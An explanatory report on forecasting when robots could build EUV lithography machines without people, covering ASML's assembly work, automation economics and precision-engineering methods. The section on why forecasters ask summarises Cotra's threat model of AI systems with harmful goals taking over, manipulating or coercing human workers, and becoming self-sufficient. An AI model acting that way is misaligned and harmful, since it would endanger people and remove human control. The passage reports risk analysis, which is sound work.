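# When Could Robots Build Chip-Making Machines on Their Own?

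## What would count as robots building a chip-making machine

A lithography machine, or scanner, prints the pattern of a computer chip onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. imec, a Belgian chip research centre, says its scanner, one of the newest models, is the size of a double-decker bus and weighs around 150 tons. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the type that the most advanced chips require. People who forecast artificial intelligence now seriously consider whether and when robots could build these machines without human hands or remote control, and their answers differ by decades. They disagree partly because they have different views of robots, and partly because "build" can mean either bolting together delivered parts or running every mine and factory behind those parts.

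### What the machine does

ASML's *Lithography principles* describes the machine as essentially a projector. Light picks up the pattern from a master copy, called a mask or reticle, and optics shrink the pattern and focus it onto a light-sensitive wafer. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. According to ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics*, it prints almost 100 copies on each wafer and processes up to 275 wafers an hour. Chips have many layers, so each new pattern must line up with those already printed. TechSpot's *ASML's most advanced EUV machine is now central to Intel's comeback strategy* reports that a recent model, the EXE:5200B, aligns them to within 0.7 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre).

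How small a pattern the machine can print follows from a formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus, and k₁ accounts for everything else in the process. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, for example at a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while the newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives a resolution of 13 nanometres for machines with an NA of 0.33 and 8 nanometres for those with an NA of 0.55, so k₁ is about 0.32 in both cases. With the same k₁, a 193-nanometre machine could resolve features no smaller than about 46 nanometres, even with an NA of 1.35, the highest ASML reaches in DUV.

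The short wavelength makes the machine very hard to build. No lamp gives off this light, so a generator shoots droplets of molten tin into a vacuum, where one laser pulse flattens each droplet and a stronger pulse vaporises it into a plasma that emits EUV. ASML says this happens 50,000 times a second and imec says 100,000, perhaps because they are describing different models. Nearly every material absorbs the light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses, each with more than 100 layers. ASML's *Lenses & mirrors* says that if a mirror were the size of Germany, its tallest mountain would be one millimetre high.

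Precision equipment means machines that work to an accuracy of micrometres or nanometres, including measuring machines, machine tools and scanners. The scanner is the hard test case because it needs nearly every kind of precision at once. Each optical component has to sit within a nanometre of its proper place. Sensors check the wafer's position some 20,000 times a second, to about 60 picometres, which is less than the width of a silicon atom. While the machine prints, the reticle accelerates at up to 15 times the force of gravity and the wafer at up to 5 times in the opposite direction, and the two have to stay in step to the nanometre. ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years developing extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography.

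Robots that could build such a scanner could very probably build a good lathe, but the reverse doesn't follow. Robots that failed to build the scanner might still be able to build simpler equipment. The precision figures describe the finished machine in operation, when thousands of small actuators inside the optics continually adjust lenses and mirrors to cancel distortions from heating of a few thousandths of a degree. A technician who bolts a mirror assembly into its frame doesn't position it to the nanometre by hand, and a robot wouldn't have to either.

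### The vocabulary of the question

Engineers distinguish accuracy from repeatability. ISO (2025), the international standards body, defines a robot's accuracy in its draft robot vocabulary as the difference between the commanded position and the average position the robot reaches, and its repeatability as how closely repeated attempts agree. A bathroom scale that shows two kilos too many every morning is repeatable but not accurate. Its owner can subtract the two kilos, and engineers correct robots in much the same way. An error that changes from one attempt to the next is much harder to remove.

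Clearance is the gap between a part and the hole or slot it has to enter. A drawer with two millimetres of clearance slides in even when pushed carelessly, but with only a tenth of a millimetre it jams if it goes in crooked. Assembling parts with small clearances takes dexterity, the ability to handle, fit and adjust objects with controlled force and position. People use dexterity to button a shirt without looking. Machine vision is the use of cameras and software to find, measure and inspect objects. A car park camera that reads number plates is a simple example.

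ISO (2021) defines autonomy as a robot's ability to perform its intended tasks based on its current state and what it senses, without human intervention, and treats it as a matter of degree. A job that lasts for weeks needs a high degree of autonomy because the robot has to detect and correct its own mistakes. A dishwasher can run unattended for two hours, but if a plate blocks the spray arm, it keeps running and leaves the dishes dirty. Much of the recent hope for better autonomy rests on robot foundation models, which are large neural networks that learn from broad data to turn camera images and instructions into movements. Engineers usually then adapt them to a particular task. A robot with a good foundation model might be able to follow an instruction to put the mugs away in a kitchen that wasn't in its training data.

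### Three milestones

Robots reach the *assembly milestone* when they assemble, align and qualify one working lithography machine from delivered parts, without human hands or remote control. Qualifying the machine means testing and adjusting it to show that it meets its specification. This is a large job. TechSpot describes Intel and ASML engineers working together to install, test and validate Intel's first EXE:5200B before it reached acceptance testing. People may still design the machine, make its parts, and build and service the robots, but they may not touch the machine, steer a robot or step in when a robot makes a mistake. Speed and cost don't matter, so robots that took three years to finish one machine would still reach the milestone.

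The *supply-chain milestone* requires robots to make the parts and modules as well. A module is a large sub-assembly, such as the wafer stage or the light source, that the manufacturer builds and tests before it goes into the machine. The mirrors alone would add much difficulty, since according to imec the optics company ZEISS spends months polishing those for the newest model, and ZEISS is only one of many suppliers. People could still mine the ore and run the power stations.

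At the *self-sustaining milestone*, robots, factories, mines and power plants keep reproducing themselves without people, and the lithography machine is one of the very many things they build.

The same piece of news can point to quite different dates for the three. One example would be news of a robot with hands as good as a technician's but an elbow motor that wears out after a week. The elbow comes from *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. Lee thinks a robot like this would be uneconomical in the wider economy, but he accepts that AI systems could manage with it if they needed only a thousand or so robot bodies.

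A robot with skilled hands but elbows that keep failing might already be good enough for the assembly milestone. ASML could keep spares by the clean-room door and send broken robots out to human mechanics, so a forecaster might reasonably expect success within a few years. The supply-chain milestone would come later, because it would need such robots in a great many workshops, and repair costs would determine whether anyone bought them. The self-sustaining milestone would require other robots to make every new motor, starting from ore, and fit it faster than the elbows failed, so the robot's skilled hands would hardly change the forecast date.

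### What does not count

Factories have used robot arms for decades, and most of those arms repeat a script. ISO distinguishes an automatic mode, in which a robot executes programmed tasks, from an autonomous mode, in which it accomplishes its mission without direct human intervention. An arm that welds the same seam all day is automatic, and it depends on people to put the parts where its program expects them. Lee describes the usual arrangement, in which a simple, cheap, durable machine does 90% of the task and a human sets the box of parts down next to it. ASML's own scanners contain a robotic wafer handler that loads and unloads delicate wafers at great speed, but it does not help build the scanner. Fixed arms may belong to a robot crew that reaches a milestone, provided that no person feeds them, resets them or clears their jams.

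Remote control doesn't count either. ISO classifies a remotely operated manipulator as a "robotic device", not a "robot". Remote-control demonstrations are still informative, because if a person can seat a difficult connector through a robot's hands, the hands are good enough and the missing piece is software. This bears on a disagreement between Cotra, who suspects that today's humanoid robots are held back more by their "brains" than by their bodies, and Lee, who sees serious shortcomings in the bodies too, especially the hands.

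A chip-making machine also would not count if it were built with the help of people working under an AI's direction. Cotra asks Lee to picture unskilled workers wearing head cameras and earpieces, with an AI telling them what to do. Lee accepts that an AI might run a whole society this way a decade or longer before robots could replace everyone, if the people put up with it. They disagree about how many people this would take. Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because someone has to be at each mine, telephone pole and crawl space to do the 1% of the work that the robot can't. A scanner built this way would show that the AI had the knowledge to build one, but not that robots could do so without human labor.

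### Why forecasters ask

Chip equipment limits how fast the supply of AI computing can grow. In October 2026, ASML reported record quarterly sales of around €11.7 billion and warned that its planned supply of machines would not fully meet AI-driven demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026). ASML had planned to reach 110 EUV machines a year by 2028, at about $200 million each, and is now looking at perhaps a dozen more, according to *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, a Reuters article published by KSL.

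In that article, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that its suppliers, including ZEISS, are not the limiting factor, and one of ASML's remedies is to shorten assembly times. Both details suggest that the bottleneck is the work in ASML's own halls, which the assembly milestone covers. Labor may not be the only constraint, since floor space is also short and the first phase of a new site in Eindhoven will not open before 2029. ASML's top customer, the chipmaker TSMC, said in July that it did not expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion. TSMC said this before ASML's warning, and it may be true for the largest buyer while smaller ones wait.

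The other reason for asking concerns risk. In *Self-sufficient AI*, published in January, Cotra (2026) tried to replace the vague term "artificial general intelligence" with something more concrete. She defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She names lithography machines in her sketch of this system, between the quartz mine and the data centre.

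Cotra connects self-sufficiency to the possibility that AI systems with harmful goals might take over. An AI that killed everyone before it could run its own power stations and chip factories would soon stop working too, so it would need to become self-sufficient first. This is only limited reassurance, because Cotra points out that AI systems could manipulate or coerce people into building what they need, or could take control and keep it while still relying on human labour. For these dangers, how many people an AI needs matters more than when that number reaches zero. Cotra guesses that the number today is in the tens of millions, and worries about the point at which a few thousand coerced workers or willing helpers would be enough.

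Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI is nearly the same as the self-sustaining milestone, but it differs in two ways. First, it covers any physical basis. Cotra takes seriously the chance that very capable AI would skip conventional robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, so a forecast of self-sufficient AI is not quite a forecast about robots and scanners. Second, it depends on deployment. If AI could run power stations but people still ran them all, the AI would not be self-sufficient. Cotra accepts this because she expects chip factories and their equipment makers to automate within a couple of years of being able to. Lee is less sure they would have an incentive to. He argues that if a chip factory ran no faster without its staff, its owner would save only their wages. Cotra replies that the pressure is to build more factories, and trained people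 for them are scarce.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra replaced the single threshold with a scale. It compares how much output a sector would lose without any people with how much it would lose without the machines. Y is output with both, A is output with AI and machines alone, and H is output with people alone.

| Level | Cotra's description | In symbols |
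|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without people, output falls by less than 100% | A > 0 |
| Parity | Removing the AI hurts more than removing the people | A > H |
| Supremacy | Removing the people raises output | A > Y |

Farming shows why the losses need not add up to 100%. Cotra estimates that yields would fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machinery. They would fall by 100% without people, because no one would run the machines. Farming therefore falls short of adequacy, while chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner now only makes the computer play worse.

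Cotra applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, which she defines as the whole chain of chips, chip factories, equipment makers and power plants. She expects research to pass all three levels first. The resulting AI would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, and production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and making enough robots for it to operate. Lee objects to the claim about robots. Even with a working humanoid prototype, he thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to reach hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots.

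The assembly milestone is adequacy in one small part of AI production. The self-sustaining milestone is close to adequacy for the whole, but it must also last, because a chain of factories that relied on stockpiled spare parts could produce some output for a year or two and then stop. Adequacy is also easy to miss, since people are unlikely to rely on it right away. Cotra remarks that nobody would hand research over to AI as soon as it could barely do the work, and the same is surely true of building a $200 million scanner with customers waiting. Unless someone deliberately tests whether robots can build one alone, they will probably first do so some time after they become able to.

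## How people build a lithography machine today

ASML's job advertisements describe much of the work people do to build a lithography machine. In outline, technicians assemble parts from suppliers into modules and test each module separately. Other workers join the modules into a machine, lay its wiring and hoses, switch it on, align it and test it. Then they take much of it apart, ship it, and rebuild it in the customer's chip factory.

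### From parts to tested modules

ASML buys most of the machine from outside suppliers. They provide about 80% of its materials, according to the *Strategic report* in ASML's 2025 annual report. Only around 900 of the company's 5,100 suppliers provide parts and modules for its products.

A finished EUV machine contains roughly 100,000 parts, according to rossettisimone's *The Most Insane Machine on Earth*, which also lists more than 3,000 cables, 40,000 bolts and two kilometres of hosing. The source is a personal blog, so its numbers deserve some caution, but *EUV system assembly* (2025), a captioned photograph on the trade site optics.org, gives a similar total of about 80,000. Any total depends on whether a bought-in pump counts as one part or several hundred.

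The difficulty of the assembly milestone depends on how many of these parts arrive already joined. Robots that received a finished light source and finished optics would have far fewer bolts to tighten than robots that received loose parts. ASML's practice lies in between. It assembles its scanners in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands, but makes some critical subsystems in San Diego and in Wilton, Connecticut, and other modules in Taiwan, according to ASML's *Inside the insanely clean, precise world of high-tech manufacturing*. The newest machines, called High-NA for their numerical aperture of 0.55, consist of four modules from Connecticut, California, Germany and the Netherlands, according to Newsio's *Exclusive look at the creation of High NA* (2025).

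Module assemblers in Veldhoven do fine mechanical work. According to ASML's *EF Module Build Assembler*, a 2026 job advertisement, they fit, adjust and align components, then follow a fixed protocol to qualify the module on a dedicated test machine. Afterwards they update the logbook, comment on the procedure and record their progress in ASML's planning software. For one large section of the scanner, ASML's *EUV Assembler* adds leak tests, high-voltage tests and the handling of delicate surfaces. Leaks matter because EUV light has to travel through a vacuum, and the high-voltage tests check that the electrical insulation holds.

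Testing the modules one at a time means that a bad seal found on the test stand delays only one module. If the seal is found after the machine is finished, everything around it has to wait while someone reaches and removes it.

Some of the work is in places that are hard to reach. On a factory tour in 2019, a visitor from EUV Litho, which organises workshops on the technology, slid under a module with the engineering team's leader to look at a new mask holder among several vacuum pumps. A robot arm on a fixed pedestal could not have reached the holder from underneath.

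### From modules to a working machine

ASML calls the next stage system build. In its job advertisement *NXE System Build Scanner Assembler*, ASML looks for people to build, install and align the parts and modules of the scanner. NXE is its main EUV product line. ASML prefers applicants who know both coarse and fine mechanics. The same person may guide a module of several tonnes into place and later turn a small adjusting screw.

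Other technicians fit out the machine's cabins. According to ASML's *EUV Technician Cabin Assy*, they install electrical and mechanical components, route and secure the wiring, hoses and ducting, and check that everything works. ASML warns applicants that the job is physically active and expects them to help other teams when there are no cabins to prepare.

Technicians start up the light source separately, calibrating and testing it until it runs stably, and then hand it over to the next team, according to ASML's *EUV Service center Assembler*. The visitor from EUV Litho noticed that the laser driving the source takes up more room than the scanner. Once the whole machine is running, alignment relies largely on measurement and software.

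The team that starts up the light source also replaces parts and modules that cause trouble in half-built machines. The technicians fit and adjust the replacement, then help bring the machine back to the stage it had reached. ASML keeps a dedicated service centre for this work, so such interruptions must be common enough to plan for.

Much of the handwork follows written procedures, which would help robots. Service technicians, for example, work through "predefined action plans" in a set order. The manual skills also don't seem to take decades to learn. ASML asks for a vocational qualification, accepts a year's experience or less for some posts, and offers salaries between about €47,500 and €59,000 before shift allowances.

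Work that departs from the procedure is the difficult part. ASML wants its dismantling technicians to be comfortable with "dynamic, non-repetitive work", and in all six of these advertisements it asks for people who can solve technical problems. Job advertisements list duties but not hours, so we can't tell from them whether an assembler spends one hour a week on unexpected problems or twenty. A robot crew might cope with one hour of such problems a week but fail completely with twenty.

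### Taking it apart and building it again

After the tests, another crew disassembles the scanner and the light source and locks the modules, according to ASML's *Assembler/Dismantle technician*. The largest machines then fill 20 trucks and three Boeing cargo aircraft, according to the logistics company DHL, and need protection from shocks and extreme temperatures throughout the journey. Raaijmakers reports in *Doing nothing is not an option* that ASML's systems engineers consider transport as soon as they start designing a new machine. The size of an aircraft's hold therefore probably influences how the scanner divides into modules.

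Silicon Canals reports that ASML engineers fly to the customer and stay for months, until the machine qualifies. Intel's first High-NA machine arrived in Oregon in 250 crates. Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever* estimated that 250 ASML and Intel engineers would need about six months to install it, followed by weeks or months of calibration. If all of them worked on it full time, the installation alone took about 125 person-years. Later installations have probably gone faster, since this was the first machine of its type outside ASML.

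When journalists visited ASML in 2015, Marc Peels, who managed its facilities, gave two reasons for building a machine twice, according to Innovation Origins. ASML keeps adding improvements while it builds, and the final adjustments take so long that making them at the customer's site would be inconvenient and expensive.

A robot crew could reach the assembly milestone by building the machine only once, at the site where it will run. This would avoid dismantling the machine and flying it there, but the robots would be far from the factory's spare modules and test stands. Rebuilding a machine from modules that people had already tested in Veldhoven would be easier. It would fall short of the milestone, but ASML or a customer could try it much sooner.

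### When something does not work

Finding faults is a job in itself, and ASML has described it in most detail for machines that customers already use. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes a working day of Edison Alameda, a support engineer in Chandler, Arizona. At seven in the morning, Alameda reads the night team's report on problems from the last twelve hours. While other engineers stand at the machine, Alameda studies its data remotely and coordinates their work. If that fails, specialists in particular modules step in. Local staff solve about 95% of the problems, and a regional network helps with the rest.

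Much of Alameda's work is reading data and reasoning about it. An AI would not need a body for this, so it might take over diagnosis well before a robot could replace the faulty part. ASML already uses AI to diagnose faults and is developing AI agents that look for root causes, but it says EUV machines still rely heavily on human expertise.

Faults in a new machine are harder to diagnose in one respect. When a scanner that had been running well stops, engineers can look for what changed, but they can't do this with a machine that has never worked. Two modules may each have passed their own tests and still not work together, or someone may have pinched a hose three weeks earlier.

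### How many machines, and how long each one takes

In 2019 ASML's factory was finishing almost two EUV machines a month. The company recorded sales of 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, the latter made up of 44 NXE machines and four High-NA machines. It plans about 65 NXE machines for 2026, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Sterling and Vifflin (2026) report in *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* that ASML has promised to raise capacity by 30% in each of the following two years. Two such increases would turn 65 machines a year into about 110, although TNW reports that ASML was still "investigating" the second.

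Older accounts make the work sound extremely slow. Innovation Origins reported in 2015 that each machine took a few weeks to build and about a year and a half to adjust. The latest sales figures make that very unlikely for today's machines. The number of machines in progress follows from a simple rule:

machines in progress = machines finished per week × weeks each one takes

At 48 machines a year and 78 weeks each, ASML would have had 72 machines in its cleanrooms at once. But according to TNW, its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in July 2026 that a machine had until recently taken about 22 weeks from the start of cleanroom production to shipping, and that ASML now wanted to cut this to 15 or 16. At 22 weeks each, ASML would have had only about 20 machines in progress.

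The eighteen-month figure may well have been right in 2015, when ASML was still working to make its EUV machines stable. The two figures also measure slightly different things. For some customers, ASML now ships machines early and does part of the final testing at the customer's site, so some of the old adjustment time has moved there. The 22 weeks also exclude the suppliers' work and the reinstallation.

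The same rule helps explain how ASML can plan so much growth without building new cleanrooms, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint*. Building 65 machines a year at 22 weeks each takes up about 28 places on the cleanroom floor. Building 110 a year would take up about 47 places at the old speed but only about 33 at the new speed. ASML is also converting research cleanroom space to production, which could supply the few extra places.

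Dassen expects part of the saving to come from shorter test protocols. This suggests that testing takes up a good share of the 22 weeks, and that a robot with slow hands would delay the machine less than if all that time were manual work. A robot could also work at night. The dismantling technicians' two shifts run from 06:30 to midnight, which leaves six and a half hours free each day, although automatic tests may already fill some of that time.

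### Why fixed automation has not paid

Fixed automation means equipment that engineers design for one task on one product, like the welding arms on a car line. Whether it pays depends on how often the task comes round:

years to pay back = cost of the equipment ÷ (products per year × hours saved on each × hourly cost of labour)

Suppose a robot cell costs €2 million and labour costs €60 an hour. If the cell saves 40 hours on every scanner and ASML builds 65 a year, it saves €156,000 a year and takes almost 13 years to pay for itself. In a factory that makes 200,000 cars a year, a cell at the same price needs to save only three minutes per car to pay for itself in a little over three years.

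The scanner would not stay the same for 13 years. In 2019 ASML was building the NXE:3400C. It has since brought out the 3600D and the 3800E, and is developing the 3800F. Some of the changes would have disrupted any equipment that relied on parts being in a fixed place. The visitor from EUV Litho compared the 3400C with older versions and found that ASML had reorganised the wiring, added doors for reaching one of the mirrors, and replaced the supply of liquid tin with solid bars. The 3800E has a new wafer handler and faster wafer stages.

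A fixed cell would also be idle most of the time. At 65 machines a year, a four-hour task done once per machine would occupy the cell for five hours a week. A technician who finishes early can help another team, as ASML asks the people who prepare its cabins to do.

Wages are a small part of the price. Even the 125 person-years at Intel would cost about €7.4 million at the top of ASML's advertised pay range for assemblers, or 2% of the price of a machine that cost around €350 million. Field engineers earn more than assemblers and have to travel, but triple that amount would still be only about 6% of the price.

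When customers are waiting, shortening the build is worth far more than saving on wages. An EUV machine that sells for about $200 million and takes up factory space for 22 weeks brings in about $9 million for each of those weeks. Equipment that reliably took a week off the build could repay its cost very quickly, as long as ASML can sell everything it makes. So far ASML has tried to save time in other ways, and none of the measures that TNW lists involves robots. Frequent redesign may become less of an obstacle to automation, because ASML wants its NXE and High-NA machines to share a common platform early in the next decade.

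General-purpose robots would change the calculation more. If one robot could learn a new task from a few demonstrations, ASML could spread its cost over hundreds of tasks, and a redesign would require some retraining instead of a new robot cell. So it is only weak evidence against robots that people still do this work. It mainly shows that the robots available until now weren't worth buying for a factory that makes about one machine a week. As a result, robot developers have had little chance to practise this kind of assembly.

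### The work by type of task

In the table below, the precision figures for handwork are rough engineering estimates, while the nanometre figures describe the finished machine.

| Task | Precision needed | How often it recurs | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy lifting | Millimetres during the lift, and less than one as the load settles on its mounts | A small number of large modules per machine, moved again for shipping and reinstallation | Loads of several tonnes with surfaces that can't take a knock |
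| Fastening | Up to about a millimetre to find the hole, then a set tightness | About 40,000 bolts per machine, by rossettisimone's count | Cramped access, a fixed tightening order, and threads that strip if the bolt goes in crooked |
| Close fitting | Roughly 0.01 to 0.1 millimetres | Throughout module assembly, and after many swaps | Parts jam when tilted, and the point of contact is often out of sight |
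| Cables and hoses | About a millimetre or less at the connector, much looser along the route | More than 3,000 cables and two kilometres of hose | They bend and tangle unpredictably, and a bad connection may show up only weeks later |
| Cleanliness | Particles too small to see | All the time | Workers and robots both shed particles, and a touched surface may look perfectly clean |
| Optical alignment | Nanometres in the finished machine, far coarser when people place a module | For every optical module, then again after transport | One adjustment can disturb another, and slight warming shifts everything |
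| Testing | The full specification, including layers that line up to 0.7 nanometres on the newest model | For every module, then for the whole machine in Veldhoven and again at the customer's site | Long test runs, and borderline results that someone has to judge |
| Fault-finding | The right part out of roughly 100,000 | Unpredictably, at every stage | The cause may lie in a different module from the symptom, and a wrong guess can cost days |

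## How a machine becomes more precise than the hands that built it

A careful person can place a part by hand to within perhaps 0.1 millimetres. A good industrial robot arm returns to the same position to within about 0.05 millimetres. A lithography machine has to place patterns to within about a nanometre, which is 50,000 times finer than the robot arm's precision, yet people have been building such machines for years. They use a few old techniques that turn imprecise movements into precise results, and most would work just as well for a robot.

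### Flat surfaces without a flat reference

People usually check whether a surface is flat by comparing it with another that is already flat. Someone must have made the first flat surface without such a reference. The English engineer Joseph Whitworth worked out a practical way to do this in the 1830s, using three metal plates. Weinhoffer points out in a blog post that the method needs no precision tools, only gravity and a simple hand scraper.

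The worker spreads a thin film of blue dye on plate A and rubs plate B against it. The dye marks the high spots on B, and the worker scrapes them down by a few micrometres and tries again. After many rounds the two plates touch all over. They may still not be flat, because A could be slightly domed and B equally hollow, like a scoop of ice cream and its spoon. This is why the worker needs plate C. Let A, B and C stand for the height of the bulge in the middle of each plate, with a hollow counting as negative. Two plates fit when their bulges cancel out, so if every pair fits, then:

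A + B = 0, B + C = 0 and A + C = 0

The first two equations make A equal to C, and the last makes both zero. If A were domed by 5 micrometres, B would be hollow by 5 and C domed by 5, so A and C would rock when the worker put them together. The three plates could still share a slight twist, so the worker also gives one of them a quarter turn and checks again.

Lapping works on the same principle. The worker rubs two surfaces together with fine grit between them, and the high spots wear away first.

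Micrometre accuracy comes from a comparison that reveals very small errors and a tool that removes very little metal at a time, even though the worker's hands never move that accurately. This matters for the self-sustaining milestone because robots that had lost every reference surface could make new ones from rough plates.

### Mounts, screws and light

A rigid part can shift in three directions and turn about three axes, so six points of contact are just enough to hold it in one position. Extra contacts can make it rock, as a fourth leg can make a stool rock on an uneven floor. In a common design, the kinematic coupling, three balls under the part rest in three V-shaped grooves and touch each groove at two points. When a person or a robot lets go of the part, its weight pulls the balls down into the grooves, so it settles in nearly the same position even if it was half a millimetre off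 when it came down.

Slocum (2010), in *Kinematic couplings*, reports that a simpler method, pushing a block against six stops, returns it to the same place only to within 3 to 5 micrometres, because friction at the first contacts keeps it from settling fully against the others. Kinematic couplings commonly repeat to within a quarter of a micrometre, according to lecture slides by Culpepper (2001) from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slocum reports 50 nanometres for a heavily loaded coupling with ceramic balls, over a few dozen cycles. With steel balls, the error grew from less than a micrometre to about ten micrometres after several hundred cycles, as the contact points wore.

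A coupling is repeatable, but it may hold the part in slightly the wrong place every time. Fine adjusters can correct this even if the person or motor turning them is quite imprecise. A screw that advances a quarter of a millimetre per turn moves a part by only 0.7 micrometres per degree of rotation, and a ten-to-one lever reduces that to 70 nanometres.

Whoever turns the screw has to measure how far the part has moved to know when to stop. A laser interferometer does this using the wavelength of light as its scale, so nobody has to engrave one. It splits a laser beam, sends one half to a fixed mirror and the other to a mirror on the moving part, and recombines them. Each time the part moves half a wavelength, about 316 nanometres for a common red laser, the combined light completes one cycle from bright to dark and back. Electronics can divide each cycle into thousands of steps.

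Once engineers can measure a machine this well, they can also correct it in software. They move it to many positions, record the error at each one and store these errors as a map, which the controller subtracts. This removes only errors that repeat. To correct for vibration, slow drift and heating, the machine has to measure and adjust itself while it runs, which engineers call feedback control. *Past, Present and Future ZEISS EUV Optics* (Bihr, Gräupner and colleagues, 2022) reports that ZEISS's projection optics control the tilt of each mirror to less than a billionth of a radian. They need this precision because a tilt of one billionth of a radian moves the reflected light by two nanometres at a distance of one metre.

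Feedback works only if the sensors keep still. In Mikroniek (2026), the journal of the Dutch Society for Precision Engineering, Dick Laro of the engineering firm MI-Partners writes that the best precision machines mount their sensors on a separate frame from the one that takes the force of the motors. Laro doubts that AI can easily replace the intuition behind such designs. Even if he is right, this wouldn't delay the assembly milestone, because people can still do the designing under its definition.

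### How ZEISS makes the mirrors

Makers of EUV mirrors also repeatedly measure a surface and remove material from it, but they use an interferometer instead of the blue dye and a polishing machine instead of the scraper. *Optics and multilayer coatings for EUVL systems* (Soufli, Bajt and colleagues, 2008) describes the process as American laboratories used it for early EUV prototypes. The process starts with a block of glass or glass-ceramic that barely expands when it warms up. Machines saw and grind the block to roughly the right shape and then polish it.

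From then on, the interferometer maps the height of the whole surface, and software calculates how long the polishing tool should stay at each spot. The tool is much smaller than the mirror and removes more material the longer it stays. Each round takes away only part of the error, so the mirror goes back and forth between polishing and measurement. The last corrections are made by ion-beam figuring, in which a beam of ions knocks atoms off the surface without a tool touching it. Another machine then deposits the reflective coating, typically about 40 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, each pair about 7 nanometres thick.

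Even extremely small errors matter. Soufli and colleagues give the example of a mirror half a metre from the wafer, with a ripple that repeats every centimetre. For the light to land within 45 nanometres of its target, the ripple can be no more than about 0.15 nanometres from crest to trough. Polished surfaces have since become very smooth. Slides that ZEISS showed at an EUV Litho workshop in 2021 give a roughness of 47 to 61 picometres for polished High-NA mirror surfaces.

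Measurement is at least as hard as polishing. *Optics for EUV Lithography* (Lowisch, Kuerz and colleagues, 2007) reports that ZEISS could repeat a measurement of a mirror's shape to within 12 picometres, or 20 including errors from readjusting the set-up. The best mirror had a shape error of 40 picometres, only twice the larger figure. The old instruments were no longer good enough for the High-NA mirrors, which weigh several hundred kilograms. ZEISS's *High NA EUV lithography* describes the replacement, a vacuum chamber five metres by ten that weighs more than 150 tonnes and has over 100,000 parts.

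The measuring machine is therefore about as heavy as the scanner that will use the mirrors. Robots could reach the supply-chain milestone with ZEISS's existing chamber, but for the self-sustaining milestone they would also have to build new chambers.

Machines already do nearly all the cutting, polishing, coating and measuring. People prepare the work and decide what to do next when the results are ambiguous. One such decision is how to finish a mirror, because tools that correct its shape tend to roughen it, while tools that smooth it tend to spoil the shape. Near the end of the process, each improvement makes something else worse. The remaining errors are also close to the limit of what the interferometer can measure, so the result of another round is harder to predict.

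Measurements can also depend on the person making them. Soufli and colleagues write that results from atomic force microscopes, which feel a surface with a tiny tip, depend heavily on how the operator chooses tips and how often they replace them. Their laboratory's roughness figures often differed significantly from those of other organisations.

That account is 18 years old, and much has probably become routine since. ZEISS still says that decisions often require its experts' experience, although it says this on a recruitment page. Most of these decisions consist of looking at data and choosing a tool or a setting. An AI could make them without hands if ZEISS let it learn from the records of past mirrors.

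### Closing a gap of 50,000

The laboratories described by Soufli and colleagues also tested how far careful assembly alone can go. They held each mirror in the same mount during measurement and in the finished optics, so that it would bend the same way in both. Then they located each mirror's height map relative to marks on its edge, those marks relative to steel balls on its mount, and the balls relative to the housing. A four-mirror system assembled this way, without any adjustment, distorted the light waves by an average of 5 nanometres.

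A common rule allows an error of a fourteenth of the wavelength, which is about 1 nanometre for EUV light. Mechanical assembly had brought the error within a factor of five of that limit, although nobody had placed a mirror to within 5 nanometres by hand. Adjustment, guided by an interferometer accurate to 0.2 nanometres, had to remove the remaining error.

The same reasoning gives a rough budget for a robot. It starts with an arm repeatable to 0.05 millimetres, or 50,000 nanometres, and ends at 1 nanometre.

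| Step | Error left afterwards | Reduction | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm sets the part down | 50,000 nm | – | A round figure for an industrial arm |
| The part settles into a kinematic coupling | 250 nm | 200 times | Culpepper's "common" repeatability |
| Fine adjusters move it while an interferometer measures | 10 nm | 25 times | An assumed value, well above the 0.2 nm accuracy of the interferometer |
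| Error maps and feedback correct the running machine | 1 nm | 10 times | Sensors that track the wafer to about 0.06 nm, according to ASML |

The three reductions multiply to 50,000. The split between the last two is somewhat arbitrary because adjusters and feedback overlap. The adjusters must also remove any fixed offset in the coupling, which may be tens of micrometres, but a screw has plenty of travel for that.

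The final nanometre needs a budget of its own. Slocum (2012), in *Precision Machine Design Error Budget*, sorts the errors of a machine into geometric, load-induced, thermal and process errors. If they are independent, they combine like this:

total error = √(geometric² + load² + thermal² + process²)

With a total of 1 nanometre and equal shares, each type of error may contribute half a nanometre. The arm's placement error isn't part of the sum, because the arm let go of the part long before the machine started running. Heat does add error, and very slight warming is enough to use up the total. A steel bar one metre long grows by about 12 micrometres for each degree of warming, so less than a ten-thousandth of a degree adds a nanometre.

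Dirt can undo an earlier step. A grain of dust one micrometre high under one ball of a coupling could lift that ball by four times the coupling's normal error. ZEISS assembles its optics in air with 3,500 particles per cubic metre, compared with 100 million in an ordinary room.

We can see what limits the result by changing one figure at a time. If the arm were ten times more precise, the part would still settle into the same place in the grooves. If the arm were ten times less precise, it would miss by half a millimetre, but the balls would still land in the grooves, which are a few millimetres wide. If the sensors that track the wafer were twenty times coarser, however, their error alone would exceed a nanometre. The arm's precision matters much more when a part must enter a close-fitting hole, where the robot has to feel its way in.

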